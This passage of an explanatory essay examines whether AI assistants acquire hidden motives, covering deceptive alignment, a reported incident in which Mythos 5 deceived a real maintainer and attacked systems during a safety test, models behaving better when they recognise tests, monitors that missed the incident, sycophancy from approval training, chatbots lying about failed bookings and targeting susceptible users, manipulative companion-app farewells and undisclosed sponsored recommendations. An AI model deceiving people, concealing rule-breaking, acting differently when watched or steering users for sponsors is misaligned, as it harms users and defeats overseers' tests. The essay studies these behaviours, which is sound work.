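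In a similar case, Anthropic reported in July that Claude models had attacked real systems during other cybersecurity tests, apparently because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, after a closer look, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. In one of those incidents, Mythos 5 had written several times that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated.

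### Whose aim did the deception serve?

Everything Mythos 5 did to the maintainer makes sense as a way to retrieve the data it had been told to retrieve, so its deception served an assigned task. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The term is apt because genies in stories tend to grant wishes by means the wisher would have forbidden.

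The difference between an assigned aim and a learned one would have been little comfort to the maintainer, who was dealing with apparently helpful strangers with an undisclosed purpose. That purpose is a hidden motive by the definition used here. Maria's assistant might likewise mislead her without having any aim of its own, if it pursued an instruction to sell the paid plan the way Mythos 5 pursued its data.

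In deceptive alignment, by contrast, a model deceives its own developer about an aim that nobody gave it. Such a model would have good reason to behave well in a government safety test. Mythos 5 behaved badly in one, and AISI has not reported that it did so to advance a longer-term project. In AISI's later simulated tests, the model considered in only 2 percent of runs that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether its aims and conduct were acceptable.

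Anthropic's September assessment supports the same conclusion. It covered four incidents other than AISI's, and Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight. Anthropic has an interest in such a finding about its own product, though it has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. However, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer. A deceptive model would need to be able to adjust its account to its audience, but doing so doesn't prove a hidden aim, since people without one are also franker in private.

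Hiding a misdeed is likewise different from hiding an aim. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that the earlier Claude Mythos Preview sometimes tried to conceal that it was breaking rules. The model's deliberately widened margin of error may be an example of this. A pupil who copies an essay and changes a few words wants to avoid being caught, but the copying needn't serve any larger plan.

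AISI assigned Mythos 5 the task, but nobody assigned it the rule "complete the task, whatever it does to other people". If training left the model with a disposition like that, it resembles the program that learned to head for red things. Developers wanted tasks completed in acceptable ways but rewarded completion, and the two may mostly have coincided during training. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps to finish the task, but they lacked the information to check. Anthropic, which has that information, found examples of biased reasoning in its training records. These didn't become more frequent as training went on, and the company could not identify a single cause.

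There is some evidence that Mythos 5 learned something other than what its developer intended, but much less that it had an aim beyond the assigned task or behaved well in training to protect such an aim.

### Reasons for doubt

Sceptics can object that researchers have staged much of the evidence for scheming. In the blackmail scenario, for example, researchers wrote the emails that contained both the threat to the model and the secret it could use. A person who read those emails in a detective story would expect blackmail. Perhaps the model also predicts blackmail, and continues the story instead of pursuing an aim.

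This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about everyday behaviour from contrived scenes, but it applies less well to what happened in July 2026. The task was artificial, but the maintainer, the project and the internet connection were real, and AISI had not scripted a deceptive role. Models also sometimes say they are in a simulation when they are not. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found such statements in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic with one model. They therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says that nothing is real.

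A related objection is that the model may be playing a role. Language models learn from text that includes many stories about treacherous machines, so a model placed in the position of an AI under pressure might act as those characters do. On this account, the apparent aim belongs to the character and might disappear when the situation changes.

If Mythos 5 had been role-playing, telling it that the other people were real should have changed its behavior. It did in Anthropic's early replays. In AISI's replays, it made no difference to the attack, although the model could say, when asked, that the people were real. Someone could still argue that the model treated the clarifications as part of the story, and the replays were in fact simulated. But a role that the model keeps playing after being told that the people are real is hard to tell apart from a settled disposition. The remaining question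 is how many different situations bring out the behavior, which doesn't depend on where the model learned it.

Sceptics have a stronger argument when they point out that people supplied the goal in the July tests. The incident therefore can't show that training gives a model long-term aims of its own, however inventive the model was in pursuing the goal. Experiments in which researchers plant an aim in a model have the same limitation. They show that a model can have a hidden aim, but not that ordinary training produces one.

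A better test would give a model the chance to act on an aim nobody had assigned. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They had four advanced models act as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and checked whether any of them sabotaged AI safety research. A model with a concealed aim might well sabotage such research, because it could expose the aim or lead to its removal. They found no confirmed case of sabotage, but they did see frequent refusals, which show a model's unwillingness openly rather than conceal it.

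How reassuring this is depends on how likely the test was to catch a model that did have a concealed aim. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that a model has one, and suppose that an honest model never fails the test. If the test would catch a deceptive model half the time, a clean result should lower the estimate to about 5 percent:

(0.10 × 0.5) ÷ (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 0.05

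If the model usually recognises tests and would be caught a tenth of the time, the estimate falls only to about 9 percent. The percentages are invented, but they show why it matters so much whether models can tell they are being tested. The case study also predates Mythos 5, so its clean result applies to earlier models.

### Better behaviour, or better recognition of tests?

AISI's researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and tested eight models on them to find out whether the July attack was an isolated incident. Each model had a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers counted how often the models tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise.

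| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver harmful code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Mythos 5 is clearly the worst, but it isn't alone. The low figures also need careful interpretation, because the models gave different reasons for holding back. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so it might attack more often where an attack was easier. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, which is a much better reason. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it saw were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to real people.

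Anthropic got similar results when it replayed the July incident. Its newer models began the attack in 0 to 13 percent of replays, compared with 83 percent for Mythos 5. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognised a test.

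Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, and that such reasoning had become rarer in its newer models. This suggests a real change, unless the exercises also taught the models to recognise tests of this kind. More results from the same kind of test can't show which explanation is right.

This evidence comes closest to matching the theory of deceptive alignment. A model that recognises a test and then behaves well has the information described in the theory's second step and behaves as the fourth step predicts. But a well-behaved model that happens to recognise tests would do the same. These results don't indicate that the newer Claude models have a concealed aim, but the models' good scores can't rule one out.

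Developers therefore have to combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that pervades their behaviour and has gone unnoticed. The company bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each of these alone supports only a weaker verdict of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. However, a model that was good at recognising tests could undermine more than one of them at once, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that such recognition may be more common than it believes.

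Some problems have also appeared only after testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only once Anthropic's staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic also admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5. One type of monitor that Anthropic later tested on the September cases would have missed the Mythos 5 incident too, because it accepted the model's stated belief that everything was simulated. The checks failed even though Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was trying to hide its actions from the company in that incident.

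## Can training for approval produce manipulative warmth without any concealed aim?

There is little evidence so far that ordinary training gives an assistant a hidden long-term aim. But an assistant could flatter Maria, or comfort her with something untrue, without one. Training would be enough to cause this if people had liked such replies and the developer had rewarded what people liked.

### How approval selects for flattery

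Training for approval can produce flattery that nobody intended. Suppose users rate an assistant's replies with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and a man shares his plan to sell umbrellas in a desert town. One reply points out the problem, and another calls the plan bold. If replies like the second get more thumbs-up, training on the ratings will make them more common. This can happen when users were only marking replies they liked and the developer wanted helpful replies, even if the model has no information about the ratings.

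This is an example of optimisation pressure, the repeated selection of whatever scores best on a measure, whether or not anyone intended it. Selecting for approval is likely to produce sycophancy, such as the praise for the umbrella plan.

Approval can also come from paid reviewers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer. They then adjust the assistant so that it produces replies with high predicted scores, but they usually limit how far this can change its earlier behaviour. In an idealised form, training looks for the reply probabilities that make this quantity as large as possible:

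average reward − β × distance from the old model

The distance is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution is:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The smaller β is, the further training can move the model from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to explain how training can increase sycophancy, though their β is the inverse of this one.

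As an example with invented numbers, suppose an assistant has only two possible replies, an honest one that earns a reward of 0.60 and a flattering one that earns 0.70. Before training, it flatters 10 percent of the time, and β is 0.05. The flattering reply's advantage of 0.10, divided by β, is 2, so training multiplies the ratio of flattering to honest replies by e², or about 7.4.

| Reply | Share before training | Relative weight | Share × weight | Share after training |
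|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 1 | 0.90 | 55% |
| Flattering | 10% | 7.4 | 0.74 | 45% |

A fairly small difference in reward has raised flattery from an occasional habit to nearly half of all replies. Flattery would end at 23 percent of replies with β at 0.10 and at 94 percent with β at 0.02. An assistant that never flattered anyone before training would not start, because the formula only changes the probability of replies the model could already give.

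Flattery can spread even if honest replies score higher on average. Suppose honest replies score 0.60, while 99 out of 100 flattering replies are clumsy and score 0.50, and the other is charming and scores 0.90. Flattery then averages only about 0.50, but the exponential gives the charming replies so much weight that flattery still rises from 10 to about 32 percent of replies, nearly all of it charming. Shapira and colleagues give a theoretical example of such a reversal.

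Shapira and colleagues also checked whether real reward models give higher scores to agreement. They took factual questions in which the user leaned toward a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They suggest that the people whose preferences trained these models may have found agreement kinder, or may have shared the mistake.

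In a second test, an assistant produced several replies to each question and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward score. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy when the reward favoured agreement and reduced it when the reward favoured correction. Optimisation can therefore also make a model more honest, if honest replies score higher.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

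OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the company changed several things at once, its account can't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

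OpenAI's published rules discouraged sycophancy, but none of its checks before release measured it. The standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the users' positive signals, and later called that the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor safeguard against flattery because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had probably helped cause the problem.

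In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI says that desirable qualities such as supportiveness can have unintended side effects. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes another passage, in which OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and calls the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". People usually call someone disingenuous for pretending, but these replies could be insincere in tone without anyone, or anything, pretending.

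### Learning whom to flatter

A controlled experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, shows more clearly what users' ratings alone can do. They trained language models, mainly the small Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users, partly because running the experiment on real people could have been unethical.

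In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and gave it good ratings if it encouraged them. The chatbot gave sensible advice at first, but after a few rounds of training it encouraged them. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

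Most real users would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging a drug habit, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 percent of users rewarding this kind of encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions made the susceptible users sound gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them when the researchers removed that hint.

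Standard tests often missed the problem. Many of the models scored no worse for sycophancy after training, and the model that targeted 2 percent of users looked the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training improved the models' test scores but left them almost as harmful to the simulated users.

Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped more in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about the ticket, but the model learned to talk people out of the trip instead. It might ask whether they were sure they wanted to go to New York in such weather.

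The lying came from a training run without the filter, and the discouragement came from a separate run with it. In each run, training strengthened whatever still earned good ratings. The adaptation happened in training, so although it may look like scheming, it isn't evidence that any one model had a plan and revised it when the filter blocked it.

The researchers also let one of the trained models reason in writing before it replied. In that reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often accepted deceiving users for their supposed benefit. It rarely stated a harmful purpose. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its replies, so it can't rule out a learned aim, but the model could have produced the same advice without one. The experiment shows that training on approval can lead to targeted manipulation, but because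 it used simulated users, it doesn't measure how often this happens in real products.

### When a model learns to sound warm

An assistant can also become less truthful because its developer wants it to sound warm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve their meaning and accuracy. They trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, then tested the models on general knowledge, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

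The original models got between 4 and 35 percent of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training increased the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model says it is sorry and agrees.

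Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models made about as many mistakes as the originals, or fewer, so the training procedure alone doesn't explain the warm models' errors. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, so they apparently hadn't become less capable overall.

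These models were trained only to imitate warm replies, not rewarded for approval. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to sound warm may also learn to soften the truth, because warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation. For example, a friend may say "you did everything you could" to comfort someone, even when it isn't true.

The researchers used older models and a simple training method, and they don't claim that every way of making a model warm will have this effect. Still, Maria's conversation has the features that made the warm models least reliable. She is sad, and suppose she also wrongly believes she has missed the deadline to challenge her dismissal. A warm reply that left this mistake uncorrected could harm her much more than a curt correction.

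### What flattering advice does to people

Sycophancy about facts is easy to check, but people also ask assistants whether they have behaved well. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions 51 percent of the time, although the forum had decided that every poster was in the wrong.

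In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. For some, the chatbot endorsed what they had done, and for others it disapproved. Those who were endorsed rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also trusted the chatbot's integrity more and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. A developer that rewarded a chatbot for gaining trust or return visits would therefore also be rewarding it for endorsing what users had done.

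Another experiment, with 804 people, tested the effects of agreement and tone separately. Participants read a reply to an imagined conflict that was either warm and humanlike or neutral and machinelike. The tone had no detectable effect on whether they felt in the right or wanted to make amends, but the reply's endorsement of their actions did. If Maria asks whether she was right to shout at her manager, she could ignore the sympathetic phrases and still be misled by being told she was right.

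Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more reassuring result. In their experiment, 1,500 people made choices such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. They first stated which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to bring up an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Even so, among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the chatbot made more similar choices than those who did not. Of 249 experts asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected the chatbot to push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think users learned something from the advice and made allowances for its bias.

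The two results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a disapproving one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with no chatbot. Biased advice can be worse than frank advice and still better than no advice. People may also find it easier to allow for bias in advice about investments than in advice about a quarrel with a sister.

When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot even more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. If most users feel this way, training on their approval should favour moderate flattery over extreme flattery. But moderate flattery may be harder to notice.

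### Is approval really to blame?

Many researchers attribute sycophancy mainly to training on human preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this with three small models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. One test measured how much the models protected a user's self-image, for example by accepting a doubtful premise. Scores ranged from 41 to 53 percent after pre-training, and from 74 to 84 percent once the models had learned to imitate example replies. Preference training then changed each model's score by no more than 4 points. Across three tests and three models, it increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

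This is good evidence that approval ratings are not the main source of sycophancy in these models. It fits the results on warmth, where imitation alone was enough. It is also compatible with the formula, which describes how training can amplify existing flattery, not where the flattery came from.

Approval could still have had an earlier influence, because developers often use example replies written by people or existing models that may already tend to write what pleases. The three models also learned from ready-made comparisons of replies, whereas the withdrawn version of GPT-4o learned partly from its users' own ratings. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may be more to blame than users' preferences. If so, a developer can't excuse a flattering assistant just by saying that people want flattery.

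### Does this pattern deserve the name "motive"?

Some orchids look and smell enough like female insects that males try to mate with them and carry off their pollen. The orchid doesn't plan this. Its ancestors spread because they fooled more insects than their rivals did. A baker who leaves her door open so the smell of bread draws people in is also using a lure, but she knows what it is for. If the wind changes, she can put samples outside, whereas the orchid would keep producing its scent in a valley without insects.

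An assistant that flatters out of habit is more like the orchid. This is a good reason to say it has no motive, since a motive should help predict what someone will do when circumstances change. Calling the habit a motive could also mislead people into searching the model for a plan, and then trusting the assistant when they find none.

The assistant's tendency to flatter can be called a motive because the flattery is no accident. The assistant flatters because flattery earned approval during training, much as an orchid has its scent because the scent attracts insects. A user who knew this would trust the praise less.

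It seems clearest to say that such an assistant has no motive of its own, but that its flattery has a hidden explanation that matters to the user as much as a motive would. The model that Williams and colleagues trained to target susceptible users is a harder case, because it adjusted its advice to the person. But a response can depend on circumstances without a plan behind it, as when a Venus flytrap closes only after something touches its hairs. To show that the model had an aim, researchers would have to find that it kept working toward good ratings when its usual methods failed.

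Suppose Maria writes a furious email to her former manager and asks an AI assistant whether she should send it. One assistant has only picked up a habit of agreeing with upset users, and tells her she has every right to send it. Another aims to win her approval, and gives the same reply because it works out that this will please her. Maria might not notice any difference, because in both cases she reads the same words, sends the email and loses a good reference.

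Whether the flattery is a habit or serves an aim matters more for preventing the harm. If it is a habit, better examples or a different reward should weaken it, and Maria may get a franker answer by asking for the best argument against sending the email. An assistant that aimed to win her approval might give her a weak argument that left her even more certain.

### How far has training reduced sycophancy?

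Removing the warmth would not necessarily help users. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Anthropic considered Claude's help with personal questions productive in the vast majority of cases, including when it gave emotional support and left the decision to the user. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but leave open whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty.

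Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. They would subtract a penalty whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making sycophancy more common. In the example with two kinds of reply, a penalty of 0.10 would cancel the advantage of flattery and keep flattery at 10 percent. The method wouldn't remove the flattery that was already there. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a reply only hints at it or leaves out inconvenient facts.

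*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found that 17 models reversed their stance at rates ranging from 5.3 percent for Google's Gemini-3-Flash to 55.7 percent for the small open model Mistral-7B. More capable models tended to do so less often. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models and found no trend toward greater sycophancy over time. On average, those models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in the experiment, so the problem is still common.

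Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted in Willison (2026), reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of real conversations in which people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25 percent for conversations about relationships and 38 percent for those about spirituality.

After adding training data on relationship guidance, Anthropic found half as much sycophancy on that subject in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6, and improvements on other subjects too. The comparison came from a stress test in which the models had to continue real conversations where earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. The result is evidence that targeted training can substantially reduce sycophancy without eliminating it, but it doesn't show that the rate in ordinary conversations about relationships fell from 25 to 12.5 percent.

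Developers can't rely on users to report manipulation. The Decoder notes that people at first gave positive ratings to the rare conversations in which Claude undermined their ability to make their own decisions. A developer that trained on those ratings would reward the harmful conversations.

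## Do companies' commercial interests give an assistant a hidden motive?

A developer that has rewarded flattery by mistake usually wants to fix it, but a company that earns more when users stay longer or buy more has a reason to leave such behaviour uncorrected, or even to request it.

Wanting to make money isn't a hidden motive in itself. Customers in a shoe shop know that the shop wants to sell shoes, and they make allowances when the salesman admires a pair on them. People using an assistant can't make the same allowances if they don't know that a commercial interest is shaping its replies.

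### How a company's purpose reaches a conversation

A company can influence replies through what it measures, even if it never rewards return visits in training. If a manager compares two versions of a model and releases the one whose users come back more often, the manager is selecting for whatever brought them back, such as the extra question that kept Maria up.

Hidden instructions work faster, because an employee can add a sentence to the system message and change every conversation later that day. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025) reports a field experiment with an American startup's trip-planning chatbot. The researchers randomly divided 282 users into three groups. The hidden instructions asked for an enthusiastic tone for one group and a neutral tone for another, and didn't mention tone for the third. Users who got the enthusiastic chatbot wrote longer messages than the others. Both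 groups with a tone instruction bought more subscriptions than the group without one. An instruction that users never saw therefore affected whether they paid, but the experiment doesn't show that warmth was the reason, because the neutral tone also increased subscriptions.

Product features can also serve a company's commercial interests. If the assistant remembers that Maria's rent is due on the first of the month, it can help her plan her spending. The same memory makes it harder for her to switch to a rival, because she would have to explain everything again. The assistant might also send her a notification at nine the next evening to ask how the call with her sister went. The model may have written the question, but somebody at the company decided that she should get a message at that time. The company also set the limit on free messages, which determines whether she is offered a paid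 plan when her cover letter is half finished.

Finally, another business can pay to reach Maria. A training provider might buy a labelled box below the reply, which she can recognise as an ad. But if the provider pays for the assistant to say that many people in her position find its course helpful, she has no way to know this.

### What each business model rewards

How strongly a company is tempted to do any of this depends partly on how it earns its money.

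| Source of income | Where the company's interest matches Maria's | Where it departs from hers |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | She renews if the help is worth the price | Selling her an upgrade while she is upset, or making it hard to leave |
| Advertising | She gets free access, and perhaps an ad for a job she wants | Prolonging conversations to show more ads, or accepting advertisers who profit from her lack of money |
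| Billing per use | Whoever pays will stop if the answers are useless | Longer answers and unnecessary follow-up questions |
| Companionship | She wants company and gets it | Keeping her when she meant to leave |

A flat subscription gives a company less reason to prolong conversations than people might expect. Suppose a plan costs $20 a month and each reply costs the company one cent. A subscriber who gets 300 replies leaves the company $17, while one who gets 2,500 costs it $5 more than she pays. Like a gym, the company earns the most from people who keep paying but rarely use the service. But they have to feel that the plan is worth keeping, so the company still has an interest in making an assistant they would miss.

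A company that bills per use earns money from every extra reply, so it has an incentive to prolong conversations. But its customers are often businesses, which can compare bills and complain about padding. These businesses may want conversations to be shorter than the user needs. If Maria's former employer paid by the message for an assistant to help dismissed staff, it might prefer her conversations to be short, even when she needed a long one.

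Advertising has the worst reputation of the four, but according to *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), people who used AI for free preferred a version with ads, while paying subscribers preferred to keep subscribing. Maria, who has just lost her income, might well prefer ads too.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer a friendship or romance with an AI character. They earn money through subscriptions, in-app purchases and ads, all of which bring in more when users stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what these apps do when a user tries to leave. The researchers had a language model play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say it was leaving. They collected 200 replies to these farewells from each of six apps.

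| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five was 37.4 percent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies made the user feel guilty for abandoning the character, hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, or described the character grabbing the user's arm.

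Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes some public good. De Freitas and colleagues had predicted that it would not manipulate users, and they take its result as evidence that an app's purpose affects its behaviour. But Flourish is only one app, and the other five apps' rates of manipulation don't closely match their sources of income. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, but Chai had the lowest rate of the five. On some of the apps, users also talk to invented characters, and a jealous character might cling to the user because that is how jealous characters behave in fiction. The audit shows that several companies with a financial interest in manipulative replies were selling products that produced them, but it can't show that anyone at these companies planned the replies.

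The tactics also kept people in the conversation longer. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, participants talked with a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell, and received either a plain goodbye or a manipulative reply. They could then leave or stay. After the plain goodbye, they sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. When it begged them not to leave, they sent 0.93 messages and stayed for 42 seconds.

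The hint of something more to say made people curious enough to stay, and the clingy and controlling replies made some of them angry enough to answer back. They didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and 75 percent of the participants had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, and one assured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long attachment.

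One person loses little by staying an extra minute and a half on one evening. But the participants had no history with the chatbot, and the experiment can't show how a lonely user would respond to the same line every night. If Maria's assistant said there was one more thing about her job search, she would have a better reason to stay than the participants did.

### When an assistant has a sponsor

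Companion apps sell the conversation itself. A company can also earn money when its assistant steers users toward particular products, and the assistant needs very little prompting to do so. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as travel agents. The system message suggested, but did not require, that they favour airlines that paid the website a commission. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at about half the price.

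Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. In a related test, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. When models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, they often didn't disclose the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose it 89 percent of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98 percent, so a model that is better at resisting the sponsor is not always more open about the sponsorship.

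In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests with ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 47 percent of the time on average. Raising the website's commission from 1 to 20 percent changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 made it recommend the expensive flight about 80 points more often.

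An agent that aimed to make money for the website would have taken the size of the commission into account, so it would not have behaved this way. The model seems to have followed the hint when it judged that the customer could afford it. The commercial aim came from the system message, and the model carried it out without adopting it as its own.

In another test, the system message told the models to promote three payday lenders, which offer small, very expensive loans, and the user described financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Wu and colleagues had found a rate of 71 percent for the newer GPT-5.1. Maria, who has just told her assistant that she has no salary, is the sort of customer a payday lender would pay to reach.

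### Do people notice?

A sponsor's influence would matter less if users could spot it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether they can with 2,012 American e-book readers. Each picked a book from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot built on one of five advanced models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

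| How sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and most were in this group. Only 22 percent of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, but those who did could usually say which books it had favoured.

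People chose sponsored books about as often with a chatbot as with a search page, unless the chatbot tried to persuade them. It did so partly by praising the sponsored books, but conversations were more likely to end in a sponsored choice when it described the other books briefly or added warnings about them. A user watching for a sales pitch may not think to question how the chatbot describes the alternatives.

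The labels didn't reduce persuasion by a statistically significant amount. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw that a book was sponsored but didn't realise that was why the chatbot was arguing for it.

The stakes in this experiment were low. When participants could swap their book for one dollar, about two thirds took the dollar, so most of them can't have cared much which book they had chosen. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the rest. People might resist more when choosing a loan. But a real advertiser would choose its targets instead of leaving the match to chance.

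An earlier experiment is closer to Maria's situation because its participants used a chatbot for everyday tasks, including writing. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that guessed its users' interests and worked suitable products into its replies. When the ads were labelled, about half of the users did not notice the label. When they were not, people rated the more capable chatbot's replies as more credible and helpful than replies without ads, and some mistook the product links for references. Once they learned about the ads, many called them manipulative.

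One participant, a teacher, asked for help with a cover letter and got a paragraph about making classroom materials with the design tool Canva. Sending the letter would have put the advertiser's message under the teacher's own name. Another participant asked the chatbot whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and it said no. Maria wouldn't learn the truth by asking either, if the system message told her assistant to keep its sponsors secret.

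She could, however, ask for a neutral table of all the flights before asking for a recommendation. Maier and colleagues found that when users did this, the ten open models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 47 to 1 percent. This works only for someone who thinks of it and has the options in front of her. The researchers doubt that it would help a person in financial distress, who can't shop around.

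### Advertising in ChatGPT and its rivals

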